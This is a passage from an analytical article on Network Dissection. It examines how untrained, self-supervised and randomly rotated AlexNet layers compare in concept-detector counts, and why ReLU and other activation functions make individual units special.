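| conv3 | 300,818 | 32 | 101 | 26% | 38 |
| conv4 | 1,108 | 0.12 | 166 | 43% | 20 |
| conv5 | 12,164 | 1.3 | 88 | 34% | 29 |
| conv5 | 1,200,818 | 128 | 102 | 40% | 64 |
| conv5 | 2,400,818 | 256 | 99 | 39% | 61 |

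In conv3, the nearly untrained network had more than half as many detectors as the trained one, but only about a quarter as many unique detectors. Training increased the variety of detectors more than their number. The same happened in conv5, where the number of detectors rose by 16 percent between iterations 12,164 and 1,200,818 while the number of concepts they detected more than doubled.

After about an eighth of an epoch, 43 percent of the conv4 units passed, the largest share in the table, yet they covered only 20 concepts. At least 19 of these units had the label "grass", most with an IoU between 0.10 and 0.14. In a workshop presentation, MIT CSAIL showed a car detector from the conv5 layer of a fully trained AlexNet with an IoU of 0.13. A barely trained network could therefore match grass as well as a fully trained one matched cars. Cars are surely harder to pick out, because they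 come in all colours and grass is nearly always green.

This is a good reason to count unique detectors, because counting every unit that passes would rank that early conv4 layer above conv5 at the end of training.

### Objects, parts and units that change their label

Bau and colleagues report that detectors for objects and parts began to appear in conv5 at about iteration 10,000, after roughly one pass through the training images. This is hard to reconcile with the lists for lower layers, where "sky" and "grass", which Broden counts as objects, appear much earlier. Conv5 may have had no such matches at first, or iteration 10,000 may just be where the curve for objects visibly starts to rise. In either case, iteration 10,000 shouldn't be taken as the point when object labels first appear anywhere in the network.

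Zhou and colleagues tracked six conv5 units through training. One, unit 138, matched snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data. Broden classes "mountain snowy" as a scene rather than an object, so the label covers the whole photograph. A unit that marks large areas of white could therefore come close to matching it this early in training.

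Two other units first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. The project page describes this as a change from visually simple concepts to complex ones. The change may be smaller than that description suggests, since cars are usually on roads and airplanes often on runways. A unit could keep responding to much the same part of the picture while its best label changed. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units pass through one category before reaching another. In particular, the object and part detectors in conv5 had not first been texture or material detectors.

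The lists show what happened to a few more units. In conv5, unit 57 had the label "zigzagged" at both iteration 12,164 and iteration 2,400,818, while its IoU rose from 0.06 to 0.08. Unit 38 stayed "stratified" and unit 5 stayed "red". Unit 190 changed from "striped" to "fibrous", and unit 191 changed from "grid" to "crosshatched", which means nearly the same thing.

Of the five conv3 units that matched sky or grass after nine iterations, none had the same label at iteration 27,396. Other units matched sky and grass by then. But between iterations 27,396 and 300,818, all four tree detectors and three of the seven grass detectors kept their labels. The sample is small, but it suggests that the matches in an untrained layer are accidents of the random weights, which training overwrites.

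Zhou and colleagues also took a network trained to classify ImageNet's objects and retrained it to classify places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. The researchers sorted the other 117 by what each unit's old and new concepts had in common.

| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
| --- | --- |
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

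One unit first detected white dogs, then "white", then "crystalline", and finally waterfalls. White dogs and waterfalls can look alike in a small patch of an image but otherwise have little in common. In 96 of the 117 cases, shape, texture or colour linked the two concepts. A unit can therefore get an object label by responding to properties much simpler than the object, which matters a great deal for random filters because they can respond only to such properties.

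### Networks with different random starts

Trained and untrained networks are easy to confuse because descriptions of both use the word "random". Bau and colleagues trained three more copies of the Places205 AlexNet, called Repeat1, Repeat2 and Repeat3, each from different random initial weights and for the same number of iterations. All three reached nearly the same accuracy, 50.0 percent, and had similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors.

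In these runs, a trained network's count depended little on its random starting weights. We can't infer from them what the count would be without training, because all three networks were fully trained when Bau and colleagues dissected them.

Networks can have similar counts even when the same units detect different concepts. The project page shows unit 138 of a Places205 AlexNet as a head detector, whereas the unit 138 that Zhou and colleagues tracked matched snowy mountains. These were presumably separate training runs, and a concept need not appear at the same unit number in each run.

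Other changes to the training made more of a difference. Without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, the network had an accuracy of 49.2 percent, with more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of images, accuracy was slightly higher at 50.5 percent, but the number of unique detectors fell significantly. Networks that perform almost equally well can therefore have quite different counts, and three similar counts from one training recipe don't show that the count would be similar under another.

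The trained network's count hardly changes across Repeat1 to Repeat3, which started from different random weights. Bau and colleagues list only one untrained AlexNet, so how much its count would change with new random weights is unknown. Repeating the measurement on more untrained networks would be useful.

### Self-supervised networks

Self-supervised networks form a middle group between untrained networks and networks trained on labelled photographs. They learn, without human labels, from tasks whose answers come with the data. One network in the study learned to reorder the shuffled pieces of an image, another to colour black-and-white photographs, and another to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame. Bau and colleagues tested ten such networks, and Zhou and colleagues raised the number to twelve. All but one used AlexNet or a close relative of it.

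The project page lists results for all twelve networks. The audio network had *48/256 units covering 21 concepts*, a network that learned from a moving camera had *60/256 units covering 16 concepts*, and one that learned to predict the camera's own motion had *37/256 units covering 13 concepts*.

| Network, conv5 | Detectors | Unique detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera motion ("egomotion") | 37 | 13 |
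| Moving camera ("moving") | 60 | 16 |
| Sound ("audio") | 48 | 21 |
| Places205 labels, iteration 1,200,818 | 102 | 64 |

Each of these three has less than a third as many unique detectors as the last network in the table. This fits the finding on Bau and colleagues' project page that no self-supervised network comes close to networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels.

The results for the two camera networks are close to those for the untrained one. The egomotion network's conv5 has detectors for 13 concepts, not many more than the ten in a nearly untrained conv3, and the kinds of concept are similar. At least eight of the 13 are textures, such as "striped" and "dotted", and another is "red". The moving-camera network has at least five units for red and five for "chequered", the texture that was common after nine iterations. The layers differ in depth and in number of units, so this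 isn't a clean comparison. Still, without the random AlexNet's count, one can't say with confidence that these two networks learned any of the concepts that their units match.

The evidence is stronger for the audio network. Zhou and colleagues report that some part and object detectors appeared in it, and suggest that this is because recognising people and cars helps with predicting sounds. One of its listed units has "car" as its best label, although the unit's IoU is right at the threshold. Zhou and colleagues also found head detectors in the puzzle-solving and colourising networks.

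Bau and colleagues take these differences as a sign that units come to represent what the task requires. Their example is the colouring network, in which almost no colour detectors appeared. But that network receives images without colour, so its units couldn't respond to hue whatever the task, even without training. The object detectors in the audio network are better evidence, because its input alone doesn't guarantee them.

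Object detectors also show the clearest effect of training on labels. In the workshop presentation, 81 of the 256 conv5 units in an AlexNet trained on Places365 were object detectors, and they covered 40 objects. After nine iterations, the conv3 list has seven object detectors for four objects. The layers again differ, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference.

Training on captions instead of class labels also has this effect. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-152 in their main comparison, to help caption photographs. It started from random weights, and its only supervision was sentences that people had written about the images, with no object or scene labels. Many object detectors appeared in its last convolutional layer.

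### Why random filters match concepts

Neither Network Dissection paper explains why a filter with random weights can match a concept. The explanation below follows from the arithmetic of random weights. Applying it to the random AlexNet is an inference that nobody has tested.

A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixel values under it. Write x for the list of pixel values in a patch and w for the list of weights, so that the response is w · x. Suppose that each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For a fixed patch, the responses of many such filters then also follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and its standard deviation is

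σ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. For two patches x and y, the correlation between their responses over many filters is

cos θ = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where θ is the angle between the two lists of pixel values.

According to the first formula, patches with large pixel values tend to produce large responses. Networks of this kind usually subtract an average colour or image from the input, so a large value means that a pixel is far from average. Bright, dark, strongly coloured and high-contrast patches all have such values. A random filter's response to a patch with pixels at +1 and −1 will typically be five times as large as its response to one with pixels at +0.2 and −0.2.

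The second formula explains how one filter can pick out one kind of thing. Two patches of clear sky have nearly the same pixel values, so the cosine between them is close to 1, and a filter that responds strongly to one will respond strongly to the other, even if it has not learned to detect sky. Two patches from photographs of dogs may have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel, with a cosine near 0, so a strong response to one doesn't predict the response to the other. Random filters group patches by how similar their pixels are, and some concepts in Broden have very uniform pixels.

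Sky is uniform, and so, more roughly, are grass, road and floor. These are the four objects that conv3 units matched after nine iterations.

Chequered patterns have strong contrast, so ‖x‖ is large, and they repeat. A filter that gives a negative sum at one position on a black-and-white chequerboard gives a positive sum of the same size one square further on, where black and white have changed places. Nearly every random filter will therefore respond strongly somewhere on the chequerboard. By contrast, a filter whose weights give a negative sum for light blue does so over the whole sky, which rules out about half of all random filters. That would explain why so many more of the early conv3 units had the label "chequered" than "sky".

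Filters can also differ in their response to spatial frequency, which is how closely light and dark alternate. By chance, one filter's weights may alternate at about the spacing of narrow stripes and another's at about the spacing of wider ones, so each responds a little more to patterns with matching spacing.

The scoring method sets a separate threshold for each unit, so even a unit that responds only slightly more to some patches than to others gets a mask, provided that enough of its activations are positive. Textures are then easy to match, because their labels cover whole photographs and the mask doesn't need to follow any outline.

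The match is easiest for a unit whose mask falls mostly on texture images, which is likely if the unit responds to strong contrast. The best chequered units in the nearly untrained conv3 had an IoU of 0.08. If "chequered" is as common as the average texture, a unit needs about 39 percent of its mask on chequered patterns to reach that IoU when the mask covers 0.5 percent of the texture images, but only 11 percent when the whole mask falls on texture images.

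#### The first layer of a trained network

Some indirect evidence suggests that simple properties are enough for a match. Filters in AlexNet's first layer take a small window of pixels as input, so even in a trained network they can only respond to things like colours and edges. MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the detectors in this layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Five of the 13 detectors are labelled "veined", three "red", and one each "frilly", "yellow", "purple" and "blue". The last one is labelled "sky" and has an IoU of 0.06.

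A single weighted sum over a small window can reach an IoU of 0.06 for sky by responding to a colour and brightness that skies often have, though it can't recognise sky as an object. The method gave object labels to two of the interpretable first-layer units in the Places205 AlexNet, and human raters accepted neither label.

#### Deeper random layers

In the later layers of an untrained network, each unit computes a random weighted sum of the outputs of earlier random units. One might expect these combinations to become more and more varied. For a wide layer with random weights, no constant terms and ReLU, the opposite happens. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine between the layer's outputs is

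(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

For two inputs with nothing in common, θ is a right angle and its cosine is 0. The cosine rises to 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, and to 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 after the next four. It rises because ReLU sets negative values to zero, and lists of numbers with no negative values tend to point in similar directions.

By the fifth layer, the outputs for very different patches differ mainly in overall size. That size depends on the patch's contrast and brightness, because a ReLU layer without constant terms doubles its output when its input doubles. Many units in a deep random layer should therefore be most active for the same patches, those with the strongest contrast. If this is right, the random AlexNet's conv5 may well have a good number of detectors but few unique ones.

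AlexNet does not meet these conditions exactly. Its filters have bias terms, it normalizes activations, and its layers have finite width. The calculation therefore gives the direction of the effect but does not predict the number of matches. An easy test would be to remove the colour from Broden's images, or give every patch the same contrast, then run the untrained network on them and count how many of the matches disappear.

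### Face-selective units without training

Neuroscientists have studied untrained networks to learn whether a brain could have cells for faces before it has seen a face. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reliably found units in a network with random weights that respond more strongly to images of faces than to images of other things. These units shared several properties with face cells in monkeys, and their responses were good enough for a face-detection task. Other units in the untrained networks were selective for objects other than faces.

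This is compatible with the idea that random filters match only colours and simple patterns, because selectivity and IoU measure different things. A unit is selective for faces if its average response to them is reliably higher than to other images. The difference can be small if there are enough images to establish it, and the unit can be active anywhere in the image.

A unit can be clearly selective for faces and still be a very poor face detector. If its average response to faces is half a standard deviation higher than its average response to other images, then with 200 face images and 1,000 others, the difference is about 6.5 times its standard error, and any reasonable test would detect it. But in a large collection where one image in a hundred shows a face, only about 4 percent of the images in the top half percent by response would show one, assuming the responses follow a normal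 distribution.

A unit passes in Network Dissection only if its strongest activations fall on the labelled pixels often enough and cover a fair share of those pixels across the whole collection. The selectivity test measures neither, so its result does not show whether a face-selective unit in a random network would pass for "head".

The finding does count against using the comparison with untrained networks to claim that a network with random weights contains no information about objects. Random layers keep a lot of information about the image, and some of their units happen to respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. A low number of unique detectors shows only that few units match a labelled concept closely enough to pass the threshold.

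### How much to subtract from a trained network's count

The simplest correction is to subtract the untrained count from the trained one. For conv3, that leaves 38 − 10 = 28 concepts, so about a quarter of the final score was already there after nine iterations. For conv5, the layer used in most of the published comparisons, neither paper reports an untrained count. If it is also about 10, it is 16 percent of the 61 concepts at the last snapshot. If it is 20, as in conv4 after 1,108 iterations, it is about a third. An untrained conv5 would need more than 30 concepts to account for half of the trained score, and the two earliest snapshots in the table, with 10 and 20 concepts, don't suggest a number that high.

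Subtraction treats all concepts alike, though. The lists suggest that it would be more informative to compare the best IoU for each concept in the two networks and count only the concepts for which the trained network does clearly better. In conv3, the best match for "sky" had an IoU of 0.09 after nine iterations and 0.06 after 27,396, so a sky detector in that layer is not evidence of learning, even if the trained network arrived at it differently. At iteration 27,396, the same layer also had a unit for "skyscraper" with an IoU of 0.13, and "skyscraper" was not among the objects it matched after nine iterations. This comparison requires dissecting several untrained networks, so that the best random match for each concept doesn't depend on one filter that happens to match well.

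One random network may be enough for comparing overall counts with a trained network that detects around 60 concepts. If the matches for different concepts were independent, a count that averages 10 would have a standard deviation of at most about 3 across sets of random weights. Concepts that look alike tend to appear together, so the true variation may be somewhat larger, but it would still be small compared with the gap between 10 and 60. The egomotion network detects only 13 concepts, which could be within the range that random weights produce.

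The restriction to AlexNet is a bigger problem. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's conv5, so an untrained ResNet has many more chances to match a concept by accident. Zhou and colleagues rank the architectures by their number of unique detectors, with ResNet first and AlexNet last, but they list an untrained version only for AlexNet. They also found many more unique detectors when they widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added little. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that no more concepts were useful for classifying scenes. Part of the initial gain could also come from testing three times as many filters against the same list of concepts, and an untrained network of the same width would show how large that part is.

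## Rotating a trained layer

The rotation test changes only the axes of a trained layer. Bau and colleagues ran it on the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205.

### Drawing and applying Q

The rotation has to be random, with every orientation of the 256 axes equally likely. Bau and colleagues start from a 256 × 256 matrix A whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. They then use the Gram-Schmidt procedure to make its columns perpendicular to one another. The procedure takes each column in turn, subtracts the parts that lie along the earlier columns, and scales what remains to length 1. This factorises A as QR, where Q is orthogonal and R has only zeros below its diagonal.

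No orientation is more likely than another, because the probability density of A depends only on the sum of its squared entries, which rotation doesn't change. Flipping the sign of a column of Q and of the matching row of R gives the same A, and which version numerical software returns may follow a systematic pattern. Bau and colleagues therefore require the diagonal of R to be positive, which leaves one possible Q for each A. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released also computes the determinant of Q, which is 1 for a rotation and −1 if Q includes a mirror reflection. If it is −1, the code flips the sign of one row. Q is then a uniform draw from SO(256), the set of all rotations in 256 dimensions.

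The code runs the network on each Broden image as usual. At every position of the conv5 maps, it then replaces the list of 256 activations f(x) with r = Qf(x), so that rotated unit i has the value

r_i = Q_i1 f_1 + Q_i2 f_2 + … + Q_i256 f_256

The same Q applies at every position in every image, so each rotated unit has its own activation map. Network Dissection scores rotated units the same way it scores ordinary ones, with a separate threshold for each unit.

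Bau and colleagues used Caffe, and in its standard definition of AlexNet, ReLU overwrites the values of conv5. Q therefore most likely mixes activations that are already zero or positive.

### What mixing does to a detector

Each row of Q is a random direction of length 1, and its 256 weights behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/16. Each weight has a 0.27 percent chance of exceeding 3/16 in absolute value, so about half of rows have at least one weight that large, and a rotated unit's largest weight is typically about 0.19. Its square is less than 0.04, so even the unit with the largest share contributes under 4 percent of the total squared weight. The 32 largest weights together contribute about half.

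A simple model shows what this does to a detector. Suppose that lamps cover 0.5 percent of the pixels. Elsewhere, the activations of all units are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. On lamps, one unit's average activation is 1.87 standard deviations higher. About 21 percent of this unit's mask then lies on lamps, and its IoU is 0.12. This is realistic, since *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, shows a lamp unit with the same IoU.

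After a full rotation, the largest positive weight that any rotated unit has on the lamp unit is about 0.18. That rotated unit's average activation rises by only 0.33 standard deviations on lamps, and its IoU is about 0.006, compared with a chance level of 0.0025. Even if the original lamp unit were nearly perfect, with a rise of six standard deviations and an IoU of 0.97, the rotated unit's IoU would be about 0.03, which is too low to pass.

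The outcome is different if lamps change the activity of many units slightly. The changes in the 256 units' averages, measured in standard deviations, form a vector whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Rotation preserves this length but changes how much each unit contributes to it. The rotated unit with the largest share changes by about 0.18 times the length, so in this model a concept passes after rotation if the length is at least about 6.6. A hundred units that each change by 0.66 standard deviations are enough, although none of them would pass alone.

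Rotation can therefore create detectors as well as destroy them, and the change in the count is the number created minus the number destroyed. If concepts usually lay in directions unrelated to the units, gains and losses would roughly balance, as Hypothesis 1 predicts. A large net loss means many concepts depend on one unit or very few.

### Partial rotations

Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes part of the way. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 turns, each in its own plane and by its own angle θ between 0 and 180 degrees. A Schur decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, finds these planes and angles. Multiplying every θ by a number α between 0 and 1 gives the partial rotation Q^α, which leaves the units unchanged at α = 0 and equals Q at α = 1. In the example with the fur and wheel units, where the full turn is 45 degrees, α = 0.5 gives a turn of 22.5 degrees.

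A partly rotated unit keeps some weight on the unit it started from. Averaged over all units, this weight is the mean of the diagonal entries of Q^α, which equals the mean of cos(αθ) over the 128 angles. The angles of a random rotation in so many dimensions are spread almost evenly between 0 and π (180 degrees), so the average is

(1/π) ∫₀^π cos(αθ) dθ = sin(πα) / (πα)

The last two columns of the table show the lamp model's results for a realistic detector and a nearly perfect one. At α = 1, they give the IoU of the best-placed rotated unit.

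| α | Average weight on the original unit | Share of squared weight | Modelled IoU, realistic lamp unit | Modelled IoU, nearly perfect lamp unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 41% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.006 | 0.03 |

Halfway through the rotation, the realistic lamp unit has a weight of 0.64 on itself but only just reaches the threshold of 0.04. Weaker detectors fall below the threshold earlier and stronger ones later, so the model predicts a gradual decline in the number of detectors.

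Bau and colleagues' plot for conv5 shows the number of unique detectors falling as α increases. On their project page, they conclude that interpretability is "not isotropic in representation space", meaning it isn't the same in all directions. The partial rotations support this better than a full rotation could alone, because they relate the count to the distance from the unit axes. If only the full rotation had lowered the count, the cause might have been something peculiar to that one Q.

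The code by Bau and colleagues lists result files for rotations of all five convolutional layers, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but the two Network Dissection papers discuss only the conv5 results. It would be useful to know how rotation affected conv1, where most of the labels are colours and textures, which even an untrained network can match.

### The size of the drop

After the full rotation, conv5 had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. If it started with about 60, like the late training snapshots of the Places205 network, about 12 were left. That is close to the ten concepts detected in conv3 after nine training iterations. This may be a coincidence, since the layers are different, but it could also mean that the remaining concepts need almost no training, such as sky, grass and a few textures. Neither paper lists which concepts remained.

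The 80 percent refers to distinct concepts. The papers don't report how many rotated units passed in total, so we can't tell whether few units passed or many passed for the same few concepts.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The count dropped in both networks, but more in the Places365 network. They attribute the larger drop to that network's higher starting count. Their slides give a rough idea of the difference in starting counts for objects, with detectors covering 40 objects in the Places365 network and 21 in the ImageNet network.

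Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the two networks lost the same percentage of their objects or fell to the same number. If both lost 80 percent, the Places365 network would lose 32 objects and the other about 17. If rotation left five objects in each, they would lose 35 and 16. The larger loss in the Places365 network fits both possibilities about equally well.

### The same function with different units

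Rotation doesn't make the layer less useful to the rest of the network. Let g stand for everything that happens after conv5, so that the network's output is g(f(x)). Now define a new upper part that first undoes the rotation:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

Given the rotated activations r = Qf(x), it computes

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The two networks give the same output for every image, including the images they get wrong.

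A linear classifier can also work equally well on the original or rotated activations. If it computes w · f(x), a classifier with weights Qw gets the same result from the rotated activations, since (Qw) · (Qf(x)) = w · f(x). The weight vectors w and Qw also have the same Euclidean norm, so an L2 penalty doesn't favour either version. Network Dissection can still give the two layers very different scores, because it applies a threshold to each coordinate separately, and thresholding a mixture of units marks different pixels from thresholding each unit.

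The proof shows that there is an upper part that can use the rotated layer, but training might fail to find it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an AlexNet trained on Places365. They froze all the layers up to pool5, a step after conv5 that shrinks each activation map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Then they reset and retrained the three fully connected layers above it, fc6, fc7 and fc8, once with the original pool5 output and once with a full random rotation between pool5 and fc6.

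| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
| --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained without rotation | 51.9% |
| Retrained with rotation | 51.7% |

The rotated version improved by 1.4 points and the unrotated one by 1.6. Zhou and colleagues give one figure for each condition, and the 0.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The rotation was unlikely to do much harm because each fc6 unit first computes a weighted sum of the pool5 values, and a suitable choice of weights cancels the rotation exactly.

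This works because the rotation comes after ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues ran a similar test with the rotation before ReLU, in a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random orthogonal matrix, froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. For comparison, they also reordered the layer's units and multiplied each by a random positive number. Neither change affects which values ReLU sets to zero. Over ten trials, the orthogonal matrix reduced accuracy considerably more than the reordering and rescaling did because, as in the fur and wheel example, the later layers couldn't recover the information ReLU had erased.

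Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of a layer's discriminative power (its usefulness for telling classes apart) nor a requirement for it. This holds for the layer's coordinates, but the rotated network as a whole still contains interpretable units. The function g′ first computes Qᵀr, which restores the original 256 units with all their detectors. The retrained network doesn't include this step, but the original conv5 units are still there below the rotation.

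### Objections to the test

Thomas Crosley and Wonjoon Goo raised several objections in a course presentation on the original paper. One was that the result depends on the particular rotation matrix, so Bau and colleagues should have repeated the test and reported means and standard deviations.

A single rotation is a fairly large sample because it provides 256 random directions that are almost independent. If 12 concepts survive on average, and each survives independently of the others, the standard deviation of the count is at most about 3.5. A single rotation would then usually leave between 5 and 19 of 60 concepts, a drop of 68 to 92 percent. The 80 percent figure is therefore imprecise, but a single rotation would be very unlikely to produce a drop that large if there were no real effect. The ten repeats by Zhou and colleagues leave little doubt that the effect is real, although they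 used two AlexNets other than the one that gave the 80 percent figure.

A 90-degree turn between two axes exchanges two units and reverses the sign of one of them. Crosley and Goo also wrote that such a turn doesn't affect the number of unique detectors, which is almost right, but the reversed unit will probably stop being a detector. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the reversed unit's highest value is zero, and it takes this value wherever the original unit was inactive, which may be most of the image.

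A rotation can move every axis by 90 degrees without changing the number of detectors. One way to do this is to divide the 256 units into 128 pairs and swap the units in each pair without changing any signs. A single swap is a reflection, but 128 of them make a proper rotation. No unit then has any weight on itself, which is also true on average for a random rotation at α = 1. The count stays the same because the layer contains the same units in a different order. So detectors disappear because their weight spreads over many axes, not because of the size of the angle. A random rotation nearly always spreads the weight, since a unit's largest weight is about 0.19 and a swap would need a weight of 1.

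#### Only the highest values count

The test is slightly unfair to rotated units because Network Dissection ignores a unit's lowest values. A rotated unit has positive and negative weights, so its lowest values might pick out a concept as well as its highest do. An ordinary unit loses nothing this way, because ReLU sets its lowest values to zero.

This effect is limited because the matrix −Q is also a rotation and is as likely to be drawn as Q. The lowest values would therefore yield as many unique detectors on average as the highest, and counting both could at most double the number. If 20 percent of the concepts survive on average when only the highest values count, at most 40 percent would survive when both count, which is still a drop of at least 60 percent.

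#### Units of different strength

The code multiplies the activations by Q without first bringing the units to a common scale, so units whose activations vary strongly will dominate the rotated units. For example, if five of 256 independent units had ten times the standard deviation of the other 251, those five would account for about two-thirds of the variance of a typical rotated unit. Many rotated units would then match the same few concepts or none, and the number of unique detectors would fall partly because of the difference in scale.

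Neither paper reports how much the conv5 units differ in scale. An easy test would be to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before the rotation and repeat the count. The count before rotation would stay the same, because each unit's threshold would change by the same factor as its activations, leaving its mask unchanged. A similar drop after rotation would rule out differences in scale as the explanation. The objection isn't enough to defend Hypothesis 1 as it stands, because the random mixtures that Szegedy and colleagues inspected also used raw activations.

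#### Mixtures that look like good detectors

The lamp model also shows how rotated units, such as Zhou and colleagues' head detectors, can have consistent top images despite a lower IoU than the best single unit. Broden has 63,305 images and AlexNet's conv5 maps have 13 × 13 positions, so each unit has about 10.7 million activations. The mask contains about the highest 53,000, and someone who looks at the top 15 images sees only the extreme end of these.

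| IoU in the model | Share of the mask on the concept | Concept among the 15 highest activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 40% | 15 |
| 0.12 | 21% | 14 |
| 0.04 | 8% | 7 |

A direction with an IoU of 0.12 looks almost exactly as good as one with an IoU of 0.25. Even a direction at the threshold shows the concept in about half of its top images. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the model assumes that all positions are independent and real activations probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Regardless of these details, the strongest activations contain a much higher share of the concept than the mask as a whole.

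This helps explain why the random directions that Szegedy and colleagues inspected looked as meaningful as individual units. The rotated layer also kept about a fifth of its concepts, so some random directions would have met Network Dissection's standard for a detector.

### Units compared with random directions

There is good evidence that single units in conv5 of AlexNet match more Broden concepts than random directions do. In the Places205 network, they match about five times as many. The effect appears in three networks trained on different datasets. None of the objections comes close to explaining it, except possibly unequal scales, which nobody seems to have checked.

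A concept may still be represented by a combination of units rather than a single one. Crosley and Goo tested this for birds and trains using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. They standardised each unit's activations, selected the activations for one concept and checked whether the main direction lay close to a single unit. The direction for birds lay close to unit 502, which stood out clearly. No unit stood out for trains, and they concluded that a combination of units described trains better. They called the overall result mixed.

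Two concepts are a very small sample, and the method doesn't measure detection directly, because pictures of trains may vary most in a direction that doesn't separate trains from other things. Still, the result is compatible with the 80 percent drop. Rotation can remove most of a layer's detectors while many other concepts, which never had their own detector, stay spread over many units. Fitting directions to data could test whether another basis would suit those concepts better than the units do.

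The project page goes further and says that networks "do appear to learn axis-aligned decompositions". The rotation test supports the alignment but doesn't show that learning produced it. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lowers the number of unique detectors because it "whitens" the activations, which would make it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. The analogy with random rotation is loose, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and doesn't remove the correlations between units as full whitening would. Rescaling alone can't change a unit's IoU, because the threshold moves with the scale. If batch normalisation does lower the number of unique detectors, it must do so by changing how the network trains.

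After retraining, the fully connected layers used a rotated pool5 about as well as the original, so they don't seem to depend on concepts lining up with individual units. The alignment more likely comes from operations that treat each unit separately, and ReLU is the obvious candidate.

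## How the activation function makes single units special

Godfrey and colleagues attribute the drop under rotation to ReLU. A ReLU network can reorder its units, or make one unit stronger and compensate in the next layer, without changing its output, but it can't do the same when it mixes units together. If this is why AlexNet's conv5 loses so many detectors, a layer without an activation function shouldn't lose any. They tested this prediction with Network Dissection.

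### What can pass through an activation function

Let x be the list of weighted sums in a layer, σ the activation function that acts on each of them, and A an invertible matrix that mixes the sums before σ acts. Godfrey and colleagues ask for which A there is a second invertible matrix B that has the same effect after σ:

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

When such a B exists, multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of B undoes the mixing, so that layer computes what it did before. The set of all such matrices A is called the *intertwiner group* of σ.

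With no activation function, σ(x) = x and B = A always works, so the group contains every invertible matrix, including every rotation. For ReLU, it contains only the matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. One of the paper's examples turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 2x₁). At a position where the fur unit is 3 and the wheel unit is 1, it gives (1, 6). The matrix can be applied before or after ReLU, because doubling a number before ReLU gives the same result as doubling it after. A negative factor would fail because ReLU(−x) is zero wherever ReLU(x) is positive, so no multiplication turns one into the other.

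| Activation function | Matrices that pass through it |
| --- | --- |
| None | Every invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering, with any positive rescaling of each unit |
| Leaky ReLU (multiplies negative values by a slope other than 1) | The same as ReLU |
| Sigmoid | Reordering only |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Reordering only |
| Power function xᵈ, with d of 2 or more | Reordering, with any non-zero rescaling |
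| Bell curve | Reordering, with or without changes of sign |

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that, for any activation function that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at a few points, only reordering combined with some rescaling of individual units can pass through it. The limit therefore isn't specific to ReLU, and a network of sigmoid units couldn't absorb a rotation either.

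Matrices that do pass through the activation function give different networks with the same output. For example, one network can have the hidden units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(2x₂) and another the same units in the opposite order, while both output 3ReLU(x₁) and 2ReLU(x₂). In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) attribute a significant portion of the redundancy in modern networks' weights to symmetries of this general kind.

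Reordering a layer's units or rescaling them by positive factors also leaves the layer's Network Dissection score unchanged, because the score doesn't depend on the order of the units and each unit's threshold scales with its activations. Two ReLU networks that differ only in these ways therefore have the same number of unique detectors. Without an activation function, two networks that differ by a rotation of a hidden layer can compute the same function but have very different numbers of unique detectors.

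### Two units and a 45-degree turn

The fur and wheel units show why no B exists for a 45-degree turn. The turn takes (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71). ReLU then changes these to (0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71).

ReLU leaves the original points (1, 0) and (0, 1) as they are, so B would have to take them to (0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). That settles all four entries of B. A position with the values (3, 1) is three times the first point plus the second, and B would have to take it to

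3 × (0.71, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) = (2.83, 0.71)

But turning (3, 1) and then applying ReLU gives (2.83, 0). The two sides disagree, so the 45-degree turn isn't in the group.

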